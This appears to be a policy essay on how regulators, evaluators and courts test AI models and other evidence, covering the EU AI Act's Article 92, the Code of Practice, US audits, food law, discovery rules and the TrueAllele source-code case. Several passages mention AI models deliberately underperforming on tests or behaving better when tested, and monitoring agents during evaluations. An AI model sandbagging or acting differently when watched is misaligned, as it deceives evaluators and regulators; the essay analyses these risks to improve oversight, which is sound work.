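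Tests with open internet access are harder to divide this way, because whoever monitors the agent has to read what it is doing and will learn much of the test. OpenAI now monitors its Astra model's reasoning during agentic work, including evaluations, and can interrupt dangerous activity. If OpenAI applied the same system to an outside evaluator's test, it could learn the evaluator's method. The evaluator could avoid this by running the monitor itself and alerting the developer only when an agent leaves the agreed scope.

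After a breach, the developer has a stronger claim to see the transcripts because it needs them to correct the model and find similar cases. Irregular wants evaluators and developers to agree on how to share this evidence before a breach occurs. Charnock and colleagues argue that settling access in advance would speed up investigations. The agreement could limit the developer to the affected runs, so that one accident doesn't expose the evaluator's whole set of tests.

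## Tests by regulators and required auditors

A regulator with the legal power to test doesn't need the developer's agreement, but it usually has to let the developer respond before imposing a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can test a hosted model without the developer's staff present and with the developer's logs switched off, but it must disclose evidence before issuing a fine. American states have so far relied more on auditors the developer hires.

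### When the Commission can test a model

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

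*Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the act allows a test on two grounds. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the act, but only if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. A developer may have to give access to its model on this second ground even if it has fully answered every request for information. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before either kind of test. The Office can run the test itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it.

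The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the possible fines. The developer therefore learns that a test is coming and broadly why, but not which questions the testers will ask. Before making the request, the AI Office may discuss the developer's own tests and safeguards with it in a "structured dialogue". The developer could use this dialogue to explain, for example, that a certain setting makes the model refuse harmless requests, but it can't insist on having one.

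The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines how much access the Commission can order. If the AI Office suspects that a hosted model helps people break into company networks, for example, the Commission could order access through an API, and also to the source code, the weights or the servers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The access must suit the purpose of the test. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of questions.

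The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track its testers, to the extent needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had to ask developers for such a guarantee. The Commission can also check compliance more easily, because it can demand access to the servers. But the developer still knows when the test happens and which access the testers are using, so it could in principle give them a better-behaved model.

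A company can be fined for refusing access alone. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the fine can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The office's first formal step, in late August 2026, was to send developers legally binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations, and that an evaluation under Article 92 could follow if the answers fall short. Staffing may limit how often the office runs Article 92 evaluations. In 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models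 wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that it needed many more specialists.

### What the developer can see and answer

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the developer a right to attend the test. The developer has a right to be heard before being fined, but no right to see the results until the Commission sends it preliminary findings. If the Commission finds nothing it wants to pursue, the developer may never learn the results.

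When the Commission appoints an expert to test a model, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with the model's developer or another over at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against an expert but don't automatically disqualify them. An automatic bar would have excluded many of the most knowledgeable people, since organizations with experience testing frontier models generally got it through agreements with developers. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on the basis of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

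If the Commission intends to impose a fine, the developer can ask for the file and receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with other people's confidential information removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer can see much more, normally the whole file without redactions. They can't be the developer's employees or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told promptly and given assurances that the expert no longer has the documents.

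The file doesn't include internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. This could matter a great deal in the hacking example. Suppose the testers asked the model for help with a break-in 1,000 times, and the preliminary findings cite the 40 dangerous answers. The developer gets those 40, but its experts would also want the other 960, to check whether the testers scored refusals consistently or tried some wordings far more often than others. The regulation doesn't make clear whether unused transcripts count as internal documents. They are more like laboratory readings than an official's private notes, which is a good argument for disclosing them. But the Commission may want to use the same questions on the next model, which is a reason to withhold the transcripts.

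The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The March 2026 draft of the regulation set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons. If the Commission imposes the fine, the developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce it, though the court can also increase it.

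The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Article 94 of the act gives developers the same hearing rights that makers of ordinary products have under EU law, which normally means at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an emergency, if the Commission sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can act faster and keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

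### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's requirements, developers mostly choose the outsiders who test their models. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Its safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treat testing before release differently from testing after release.

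A signatory to the code must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk before releasing it, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or the signatory searched early and found no one suitable. The evaluators must have experience, good information security and, if they need confidential information, an agreement to protect it. They should get enough access, computing power and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than Apollo Research and the British institute got with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

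The code does not define adequate access precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. For a minor update, it might be enough for testers to question the model and read its answers, with little background information. A partial view of the model's internals would suit a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. Full access would suit a model whose abilities have taken a large step forward, or one whose release depends on the result of the evaluation. The first level would rarely reveal that a model was deliberately underperforming on a test, so the developer's view of whether an update is minor matters a lot.

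The code bars a developer from storing or analysing these evaluators' exchanges with its model without the evaluators' express permission (Appendix 3.5). This protects the evaluators' questions more strongly than most private contracts do, but they still have to trust the developer to comply.

After release, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). The developer may store and study the results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can't train on the exchanges without permission. This rule is weaker than the one for tests before release, because a developer could block only the wording that worked in the tests and claim to have reduced the risk.

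Measure 3.5 also forbids legal or technical retaliation against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. A developer could not sue them or close their accounts for this, provided they don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing faults. In all but exceptional cases, that procedure can't delay publication beyond 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings. This limit is about six weeks, half the usual period of confidentiality in the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed.

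These rules give little help to a professor who tests a chatbot without the developer's invitation. She can apply for access, but the developer sets and publishes the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, including whether a developer has financial or managerial influence over them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a July 2026 workshop about the system, says the office's views may still change. An official score could make it harder for a developer to reject a strong applicant or choose a weak one.

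The EU's rules for evaluators who work inside a company are less settled. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 and includes questions about when a developer may redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. Developers and evaluators are now arguing over the same points in their private contracts.

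### Buying a product under a false name

Because an Article 92 request warns the developer, the Commission can't be sure that ordinary customers get the model it tested. Regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen cars that recognized the official test. EU product law offers a way around it. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020 lets the national authorities that check products on the market make unannounced inspections, buy samples under a cover identity, and inspect and reverse-engineer those samples to find breaches and collect evidence.

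The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and lets authorities use them remotely. An official could therefore subscribe to a companion chatbot under an invented name, without telling the company, to check whether the chatbot discloses that it is a machine or uses manipulative techniques that the act bans. The company's logs would show the conversation but not who was behind it, provided the official's account and questions looked ordinary.

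A hosted product is harder to take apart than a physical one because the buyer never receives the program, so the official can only infer how it works from its answers. To learn more, the authority has to identify itself and ask for documents and training data. It can also demand the source code of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, but only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. As with a general-purpose model, the company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the authority takes action against its product.

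The EU's 2024 AI Act also gave the AI Office a market authority's powers over products that run on their maker's own model, including the best-known chatbots. A covert account would complement an Article 92 test. If the official access produced 40 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts and an ordinary account with the same product settings produced 120, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether it had received the same model as ordinary users.

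### Audits in the United States

Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must check whether the developers comply with the section of the law that also requires them to publish a safety framework. In the framework, developers must explain, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks.

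A compliance audit may not involve testing the model. If a developer's framework promises that outsiders will test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, an auditor could confirm from contracts and reports that the tests took place, without querying the model. Such an audit would make it hard for a company to hide that it had dropped its tests. But it would not reveal that the tests were too easy unless the auditor had the skill and access to examine them.

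The developer also hires its own auditor, so surprise audits are unlikely and the auditor has a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies for this conflict of interest, which also exists in financial auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving to a company they had audited. A developer's employees would also have to wait before becoming auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accounting firms of American public companies.

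Two California bills of 2025 dealt more with who may audit than with what an auditor may see. One of them, SB 813, as introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, considering whether each body was independent of the AI industry. Developers would have applied for certification voluntarily, and it would have given them some protection against lawsuits over injury or damage. That protection could persuade a reluctant developer to open its model, but it would also make a careless certification more harmful, because an injured person would find it harder to win in court.

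AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on conflicts of interest. A register would help a developer or regulator find out whether an auditor had a poor record, but it would not give the auditor access to the developer's premises.

The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. Because no statute backs the auditor, access, notice and publication depend largely on a contract with the company. OpenAI links its agreements with Apollo and three other evaluators to the accord, and under those agreements it controls much of what the evaluators see.

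### How food and drug law makes up for an absent manufacturer

Food inspectors routinely test products in the laboratory without the manufacturer present. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, inspectors may enter a factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and handing over a written notice, which they can do on arrival. They must leave a receipt for any samples they take. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analyses food from the factory for filth or decay, it must promptly send the owner a copy of the results. The FDA must also generally give part of any official food or drug sample, on request, to the owner or the company named on the label. Exceptions include samples that cannot be preserved for a meaningful second analysis.

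Article 35 of the EU's food control law, Regulation 2017/625, gives a business whose goods inspectors have sampled the right to a second opinion, in which another qualified expert reviews the paperwork at the business's expense. If the business asks at the time of sampling, and it is practical, the inspectors must take enough for a second test. Officials may also order food online without identifying themselves, but once they have it they must tell the seller that it was for an official check, and the seller still has the right to a second opinion. These rules do not stop officials from acting quickly against a danger.

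These safeguards work because the evidence is still available after the first test. If a dairy doubts a laboratory's finding of listeria, its own scientist can test what remains of the same batch. Watching the first technician would have been little help, because a contaminated instrument looks much like a clean one.

### Whether these safeguards work for a model

Testing doesn't use up a model, so the regulator and the developer can test exact copies. This is better than splitting a physical sample such as a tub of yoghurt, because bacteria may have grown in one half and not in the other. The developer already has the model, so to check a regulator's result it mainly needs the exact version and settings, the questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

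Food inspectors keep the sample they test, but the developer of a hosted model usually holds the only copy and may have replaced it by the time preliminary findings arrive. The implementing regulation doesn't require anyone to keep the tested version, although the Commission could probably demand this as a condition of access. A hash of the weights would help show that nobody had changed them. The regulation also doesn't specify what record the testers must make. This is a serious gap when the Commission has ordered the developer to switch off its logs, since the Commission's record may then be the only one.

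A second test will rarely give exactly the same result, because the model's answers vary. If the testers got 40 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, an identical second run would usually produce between 23 and 57. A developer that got 30 would not have disproved the finding, but one that got 5 would have good reason to ask what had gone wrong. Food inspectors face a similar problem when contamination is uneven, and the EU rules on when a second sample is worthwhile allow for it.

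A bigger problem is that the developer may have only three weeks to answer preliminary findings, while under the code at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer could rerun 1,000 questions in an afternoon, but it could not repeat a careful study of whether the model helps novices plan an attack unless the Commission extended the deadline.

The developer could also train its next model on any questions it receives. The implementing regulation partly solves this by letting outside experts see material that the developer's own staff can't. An expert could check the scoring and rerun the test without showing the questions to the company's engineers, provided the developer left its logging off for the second test too. However, this excludes the engineers, who are often the most likely to know why the model gave a strange answer.

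Some agent tests cannot be fully repeated. If the British institute's exercise were run again, the internet would be different and the agents might harm somebody. Such a test is like a food sample that spoils, so the developer has to rely on an expert's review of the record, as EU food law allows when too little is left to test. The institute's own records were good enough to reveal the error in its instructions.

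The safeguards are weakest when the Commission acts before the developer can respond. If a similar error in the instructions made a model look dangerous, the developer's engineers might spot it within an hour of seeing the set-up. Without their help, the error could take weeks to surface, while customers went without the model. A dairy faces the same risk when inspectors recall its yoghurt because of a mistaken test. Food law accepts that risk because waiting could leave a poisonous product on the shelves.

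## Notice and attendance when a product is tested for a lawsuit

A court can usually wait for both sides to examine the evidence, while a food inspector worried about poison often can't wait. Even so, a party to an American lawsuit has no general right to watch its opponent's tests. Its claim to attend is strongest when a test would use up the only specimen, and weakest when each side can get a specimen and test it alone.

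### How one side gets to test what the other holds

Before a federal trial, each side can make the other hand over evidence in a stage called discovery. One side sends a written request, the other normally has 30 days to answer or object, and a judge steps in only if they can't agree. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defense, and worth the cost and trouble of getting it. Neither side has to hand over privileged material, such as a client's confidential talks with a lawyer.

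*Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and objects that the other side has or controls. The right to test objects dates from 1970, and a 2006 amendment extended it to documents and electronic data. Part (c), reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, also covers people outside the lawsuit, so a repair shop that still has the broken machine may have to produce it.

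The request has to name a reasonable time, place and manner for the test, and this requirement can cause disputes. In *Krekstein v. McDonald's Corporation* (2022), a federal case in Pennsylvania, McDonald's wanted to test a notebook from the other side's evidence. It had described the notebook and given some details of the testing, but the opposing trustee objected that the request was deficient.

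Rule 34 doesn't specify who may attend the test. The owner of an item can usually arrange to be there, because the item is often on the owner's premises and the owner can refuse to send it away unaccompanied. The lawyers then write an inspection protocol that sets who may test the item, when, where and how, and who may watch. If they can't agree, the judge can impose one.

An owner who attends the test learns something about the opponent's case. If an engineer spends two hours on a heater's thermostat and ignores its wiring, anyone watching can guess that the opponent blames the thermostat. The protocol may therefore let the owner's representative watch the engineer handle the heater, but not read the results over her shoulder or listen to her discuss them.

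Judges are more cautious about granting access to computers. The committee that wrote the 2006 amendment noted that the amendment did not create a routine right of direct access to a party's electronic systems, and asked courts to guard against undue intrusion. A federal appeals court had already taken that view in *In re Ford Motor Co.* (2003). The trial judge had given the plaintiff, who blamed a seat-belt buckle for her injuries, direct access to Ford's databases. The appeals court overturned the order because the judge had set no protocol for the search and had not found that Ford was failing to produce the information it was required to.

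### When a party tests its own specimen

Suppose a family believes that a faulty heater burned down its house. The family's lawyer can buy another heater of the same model in a shop and hire an engineer to test whether it overheats. Rule 34 doesn't apply because the manufacturer doesn't hold that heater, and nobody has to tell the manufacturer about the test. If the heater doesn't overheat, the manufacturer will probably never learn of the result.

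The result stays secret because it is protected as work product, the material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court recognized this protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), and Rule 26 now contains it. The manufacturer can get the engineer's notes only if it has a substantial need for them and can't obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. If the engineer is a consultant who won't testify, the manufacturer can learn what he found only in "exceptional circumstances".

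Two 1994 decisions illustrate what counts as exceptional. In *Chiquita International v. M/V Bolero Reefer*, a fruit company claimed that a ship's faulty loading equipment had left thousands of boxes of bananas behind. Its marine surveyor examined the equipment soon after the ship reached Germany, and the shipping company wanted to question him. The court refused because the shipping company could have sent a surveyor to its own ship. In *Thompson v. Haskell Co.*, a woman suing over sexual harassment and her dismissal had seen a psychologist ten days after she was dismissed. The court made her hand over the psychologist's report because no later examination could establish her state of mind at that time.

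The secrecy mostly ends if the engineer is going to testify. The family must give the manufacturer a report of his opinions, his reasons for them, and the facts or data he considered. By default, the report is due at least 90 days before the trial. If he ran six heaters and four stayed cool, the manufacturer should learn about all six. Since 2010, though, the rules have kept his draft reports and most of his discussions with the lawyer private.

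The lawyer can get around this by having a consultant do the trial runs and then hiring a second engineer to testify, who repeats only the version of the test that worked and never sees the rest. The manufacturer can't easily discover this, but it can buy or build as many heaters as it likes, run its own tests and argue that the family's result was a fluke. It can also question whether the heater from the shop was the same as the one that burned. These are good remedies against a selective test of a mass-produced object, which is probably why the rules allow such tests.

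### When the test would destroy the evidence

The manufacturer can't do any of this with the burned heater itself, because there is only one. If the family's engineer cuts open the thermostat, the manufacturer's engineer will never be able to examine it intact.

In *Bozick v. Conagra Foods, Inc.* (2020), a federal court in New York called *Mirchandani v. Home Depot, U.S.A., Inc.* (2006) the leading American decision on such tests. Naresh Mirchandani was climbing a 16-foot folding ladder when it collapsed. He and his co-plaintiff thought that the locking bolts in a hinge contained a zinc alloy too soft to stay in place under load. They wanted to take out the bolts, polish them for a hardness test and cut a section from one of them for examination. They already had the ladder, so they didn't need the defendants to produce anything, but they still asked the court for permission. Magistrate Judge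 Gesner observed that if they had gone ahead without permission, they would have risked an instruction telling the jury to hold the missing evidence against them, or even the loss of their case.

Gesner drew four questions from earlier decisions, mainly *Cameron v. District Court*, a 1977 Colorado case about a tire that exploded while the plaintiff was mounting it.

1. Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant to proving the case of the party that wants it?
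2. Would it hinder the other side in presenting evidence at trial, or harm it in some other way?
3. Is there a less harmful way to get the same evidence?
4. Are there enough safeguards to limit the harm?

The first question is stricter than the usual test for discovery, because a party can't destroy evidence just to strengthen an opinion its expert already holds. In an earlier case, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a party test parts of a furnace. The party had asked only after a first trial, in which its expert had given an opinion without the test. The ladder's manufacturer and Home Depot argued both that the plaintiffs' theory was speculative and that the plaintiffs' experts had already made up their minds. Gesner noted that these arguments contradicted each other, and held that the plaintiffs did not have to prove their theory before they could test it.

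On the second question, the defendants said they wanted to set up the ladder in the courtroom and have somebody climb it in front of the jury. They had already filmed this in their experts' laboratories and could still show the jury the films. The plaintiffs planned to rebuild the ladder with one replacement bolt, so the jury could also look at the ladder itself.

As an alternative, the defendants suggested photographing the bolts inside the hinge with a borescope, a thin viewing tube, but photographs cannot measure hardness. They also suggested cutting off only the tip of one bolt, which would have avoided taking the ladder apart. The plaintiffs replied that the tip might not represent the rest, and Gesner agreed.

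Attendance falls under the fourth question. The *Cameron* court had listed six possible safeguards. Under these, the other side can photograph the object beforehand, receive notice of the time, place and exact manner of the test, watch and record it, run or join in similar tests on part of the sample, and get the results. The court can also divide the costs. In the ladder case, the defendants had examined the ladder at length before anyone cut it, had a detailed protocol and could attend, and Gesner allowed the test.

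Other judges have made the testers do more of the recording. In *Ostrander v. Cone Mills* (1988), a case about nightwear that had allegedly failed flammability standards, the court ordered the side doing the tests to videotape each one in full. The other side could film as well, unless the court found that its filming unfairly compromised the test, and could question the experts under oath afterwards. A full recording has an advantage over an observer in the room because it can be replayed once people know which moment mattered, which may be weeks later.

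A party that wants to run a destructive test has to justify it. In *Woelfle v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc.* (2020), a federal court in western New York put that burden on the manufacturer. Opponents sometimes object to a test without disputing its details. In the Conagra case, the defendants wanted to cut into the bottom of a can that had exploded, and they gave the plaintiff a protocol naming the measuring points, tools and techniques. She objected to the cutting but not to any particular step.

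Engineers have a professional standard for the same situation, ASTM International's E860, which applies before any judge is involved. It covers items that may become evidence. An examiner who expects a test to alter such an item should warn the client and recommend notifying the other interested parties so that they can take part. The standard is voluntary, but an expert who ignores it can expect questions about it in court. The burned heater would normally stay in storage until the manufacturer, the shop and perhaps the electrician had all sent someone.

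### What happens to a party that doesn't give notice

In November 1994 Mark Silvestri, drunk and speeding, crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a fence and a utility pole. The airbag did not inflate, and he suffered severe facial injuries. His parents hired a lawyer, who sent two accident experts to examine the car. One of them told the lawyer that the car had to be kept and that "General Motors needs to see the car," but nobody told the company. The car stayed in its damaged state for more than three months, until the owner's insurer sold it to a business that repaired it. General Motors learned of the accident almost three years after it happened, when Silvestri sued, and eventually found the car in Quebec.

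*Silvestri v. General Motors Corp.* (2001) upheld the dismissal of Silvestri's lawsuit against GM, even though he hadn't damaged the evidence and didn't own the car involved. Judge Niemeyer's opinion held that people who expect a lawsuit have a duty to preserve evidence and, if they don't control it, to tell the other side where it is or that it may be destroyed. Examining the car privately was not wrong in itself, but Silvestri lost because nobody else would get to examine the evidence his side had seen.

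The experts' poor inspection of the car made matters worse. To work out how fast it had hit the pole, General Motors needed measurements of the crushed metal at many points. One expert had taken a single measurement without writing it down, and later seemed to recall that it was 18 inches. The other testified that he had taken none, then gave a figure of about 24 inches after reading the company's report. By his own rule of thumb, those figures implied impacts at 18 and 24 miles an hour. The experts also changed their accounts of whether Silvestri's face had hit the windshield or the steering wheel, which anyone could have checked by looking for blood in the car.

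Under Niemeyer's opinion, a court can dismiss a case for spoliation, the loss or alteration of evidence, if the conduct was bad enough or if the loss substantially denied the other side the ability to defend itself. He thought Silvestri's side had been at least negligent and perhaps deliberate. That might not have justified dismissal alone, but the harm to General Motors did. Judge Traxler agreed Silvestri had broken his duty but thought dismissal went too far, because the company's own expert had said he had enough information to form his opinions. His objection is fair, but an expert with a firm opinion may still struggle to prove it against witnesses whose memories keep changing.

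Dismissal is the harshest of several penalties. *Spoliation of Evidence*, a survey by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, lists others, such as excluding evidence, barring a witness or limiting testimony. Like Silvestri's case, *Allstate Insurance v. Sunbeam Corp.* (1994), in a federal court in Illinois, ended in dismissal for spoliation, and the insurer had to pay the costs. A New York decision that Niemeyer cited went further on notice, holding that people who planned to sue General Motors should have told the company the date and time of the first and only inspection of a car, even though they didn't own the car.

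A separate federal rule, in force since 2015, is more lenient about lost electronic information. It lets judges dismiss a case over the loss, or tell jurors to assume the information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. The carelessness that ended Silvestri's case would not justify dismissal if the lost evidence were a computer log.

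### When the thing examined is a person

Rule 35 allows a court to order a party to undergo a medical or psychological examination if that party's condition is genuinely in dispute and the other side shows good cause. The order must name the examiner and specify the time, place, manner, conditions and scope. Like Rule 34, Rule 35 doesn't mention observers, and judges disagree about whether to allow them.

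In *Tomlin v. Holecek* (1993), a judge in Minnesota refused to let a plaintiff bring a lawyer and a tape recorder to a psychological examination, partly because their presence could turn it into a contest. Most federal courts also tend to refuse such requests unless there is a special reason for an observer. In *Zabkowicz v. West Bend Co.* (1984), a judge in Wisconsin allowed a plaintiff to have a third person or a recording device present. He reasoned that the doctor could not be treated as neutral because the defendants had hired him to advance their interests. California's state courts take a middle position. A lawyer can attend a physical examination, while at a mental one both the examiner and the person examined have a right to make an audio recording.

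The distinction between physical and mental examinations makes sense because being watched doesn't change an X-ray but may change how well someone remembers a list of words. Eastvold, Belanger and Vanderploeg pooled earlier studies in *Does a Third Party Observer Affect Neuropsychological Test Performance? It Depends* (2012) and found that observers tended to lower scores, particularly in attention and memory. Psychologists also want to keep test questions secret, since a lawyer who has seen them could coach future clients.

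The examined party gets the results instead of an observer. If they ask, the other side must give them the examiner's full report, including any test results, but by asking they give up the privilege over their own doctors' examinations of the same condition. Their own doctor can then repeat most of the tests. Repeating a psychological test works less well, because someone who took it recently may do better the second time.

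A chatbot won't answer differently just because its developer's lawyer is sitting beside the tester, so only the weaker objection to observers, about secret questions, carries over to AI.

### Announced experiments in England and absent claimants in Europe

In English patent cases, Practice Direction 63A governs experiments that a party runs to prove a fact for the lawsuit, for example that a rival's coating dissolves at a certain temperature. The party must serve a notice stating the fact and giving full details of the experiment. The rival has 21 days to say whether it admits the fact, and it can ask to watch the experiment repeated. If the rival doesn't admit the fact, the party needs the court's permission to rely on the experiment.

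The English procedure doesn't stop a party from experimenting in private first. A company can try its coating at ten temperatures and announce only the eleventh attempt. But in *Mayne Pharma v Debiopharm* (2006) the High Court held that a party that serves notice of an experiment gives up its privilege over the preliminary work that led to it, so the rival can find out about the ten failures. In the United States, the rival would have a much weaker claim to those results if a separate consultant did the preliminary work. The English procedure also lets the rival watch the experiment before trial, when it can still point out a mistake at little expense. The procedure does cost more, because someone has to pay to repeat the experiment.

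The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and hears patent cases for 18 EU countries, excludes a different party, the one that asked for the inspection. Suppose a company believes that a competitor's factory is secretly using its patented process. Under Article 60 of the agreement that created the court, a judge can order an inspection of the factory even before the company has sued, and without warning the competitor if evidence might disappear. A person appointed by the court carries out the inspection. The company can send an independent professional named in the order, but the court's rules of procedure exclude its directors and employees in every case.

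The rules on notice and attendance are meant to protect secrets rather than make the result reliable. If a company could inspect a rival's factory by alleging infringement, it would have a strong motive to allege it. The rival's staff are there, so they can see what the inspector does, and they can ask the court to review the inspection order afterwards. If the company doesn't sue within 31 calendar days or 20 working days, whichever is longer, the rival can have the order revoked.

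### When the evidence is a computer program

Testing a program doesn't use it up, because it is easy to copy, but its owner may have good reason to fear that a copy will reach a competitor. The key issue in a New Jersey murder case was how closely the owner of a program could watch the people who examined it.

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had run. Some of the DNA samples on them were too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so the prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, uses a statistical model to estimate how much better a suspect's DNA explains such a mixture than a stranger's would. The results linked Pickett to both objects.

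No New Jersey court had yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists generally regarded it as reliable. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company, testified for two days. Before questioning him, Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code, the instructions that programmers write and can read.

Cybergenetics offered to show the defense the code on terms that *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the appeal decision, describes. The defense expert would read the code at a time and place the company chose, on a computer that accepted no storage devices, while a company representative supervised and a video camera recorded the whole session. He could take notes only by hand and would have to give them to the company. He would also accept liability for the legal and financial consequences of a breach, including an automatic fine of $1,000,000.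 The company later dropped its demand for the notes but kept most of the other terms.

Nathaniel Adams, the defense's expert, had reviewed the code of two similar programs. He objected that he could not document his review properly by hand, that he could not email specialists in biology or statistics, and that a rigorous inspection required running the code as well as reading it. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability. Perlin had estimated that the program had about 170,000 lines and that somebody reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. He was arguing that reading the code was pointless, but his estimate also suggests that a reviewer with only a pen would make little progress.

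The court postponed argument at least seven times while the two sides tried to agree on terms, but they failed. In June 2020 the trial judge refused the defense's request, noting that the expert could come to the prosecutor's office and take notes.

The Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court reversed this in February 2021. It held that defendants can see the code of such a program, under a protective order, if they show a "particularized need" for it. The judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's property; and anything else relevant. Pickett had met this standard, so the defense could test whether the program did what the company claimed.

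The court based part of its reasoning on other programs. After New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breath-testing machine to disclose its code, reviewers found significant errors. The court wrote that code reviews had also exposed serious faults in a DNA program that New York City had developed and in STRmix, TrueAllele's competitor. STRmix (2021) replied that some of the statements about it in the case were wrong. It has an obvious interest in denying them, but the court had relied heavily on briefs from groups that supported Pickett. An argument from Upturn, a nonprofit, is harder to dismiss. The version of TrueAllele that linked Pickett to the gun was newer than any in the validation studies that the State cited, so those studies would not have revealed a fault introduced since then.

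The trial court issued its *Protective Order for Litigation Involving Trade Secrets* on 1 March 2021. Although this was a murder trial, much of the order's wording comes from patent cases, and one clause mentions "the patents asserted in this action".

| | What Cybergenetics first offered | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | The company's choice | Business hours or agreed times, at the office of the producing side's lawyers or an agreed place |
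| Supervision | A company representative and constant video | Visual monitoring, only to prevent copying, recording or transmission |
| Records | Handwritten notes, which the expert gives to the company | No electronic copies, but paper copies of limited portions for reports and court papers |
| Who may review | Nobody with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing software | Nobody who works or has worked for a competitor; the company gets 14 days to object to a named expert |

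The monitoring clause is the most useful part for anyone designing a similar review. It lets the company watch for theft, but gives it no right to watch in order to learn what the expert is looking for. A guard who stands at the door and checks for telephones can watch for theft without learning much about the expert's work. The clause is hard to enforce, however, because anyone who watches the screen will also see which files the expert opens, as an escort at an AI company would. The order doesn't mention running the program, which Adams had considered essential.

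The prosecutors asked the appeal court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code ruling* (2021). The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused in April to hear the State's appeal (*State v. Pickett*, 2021).

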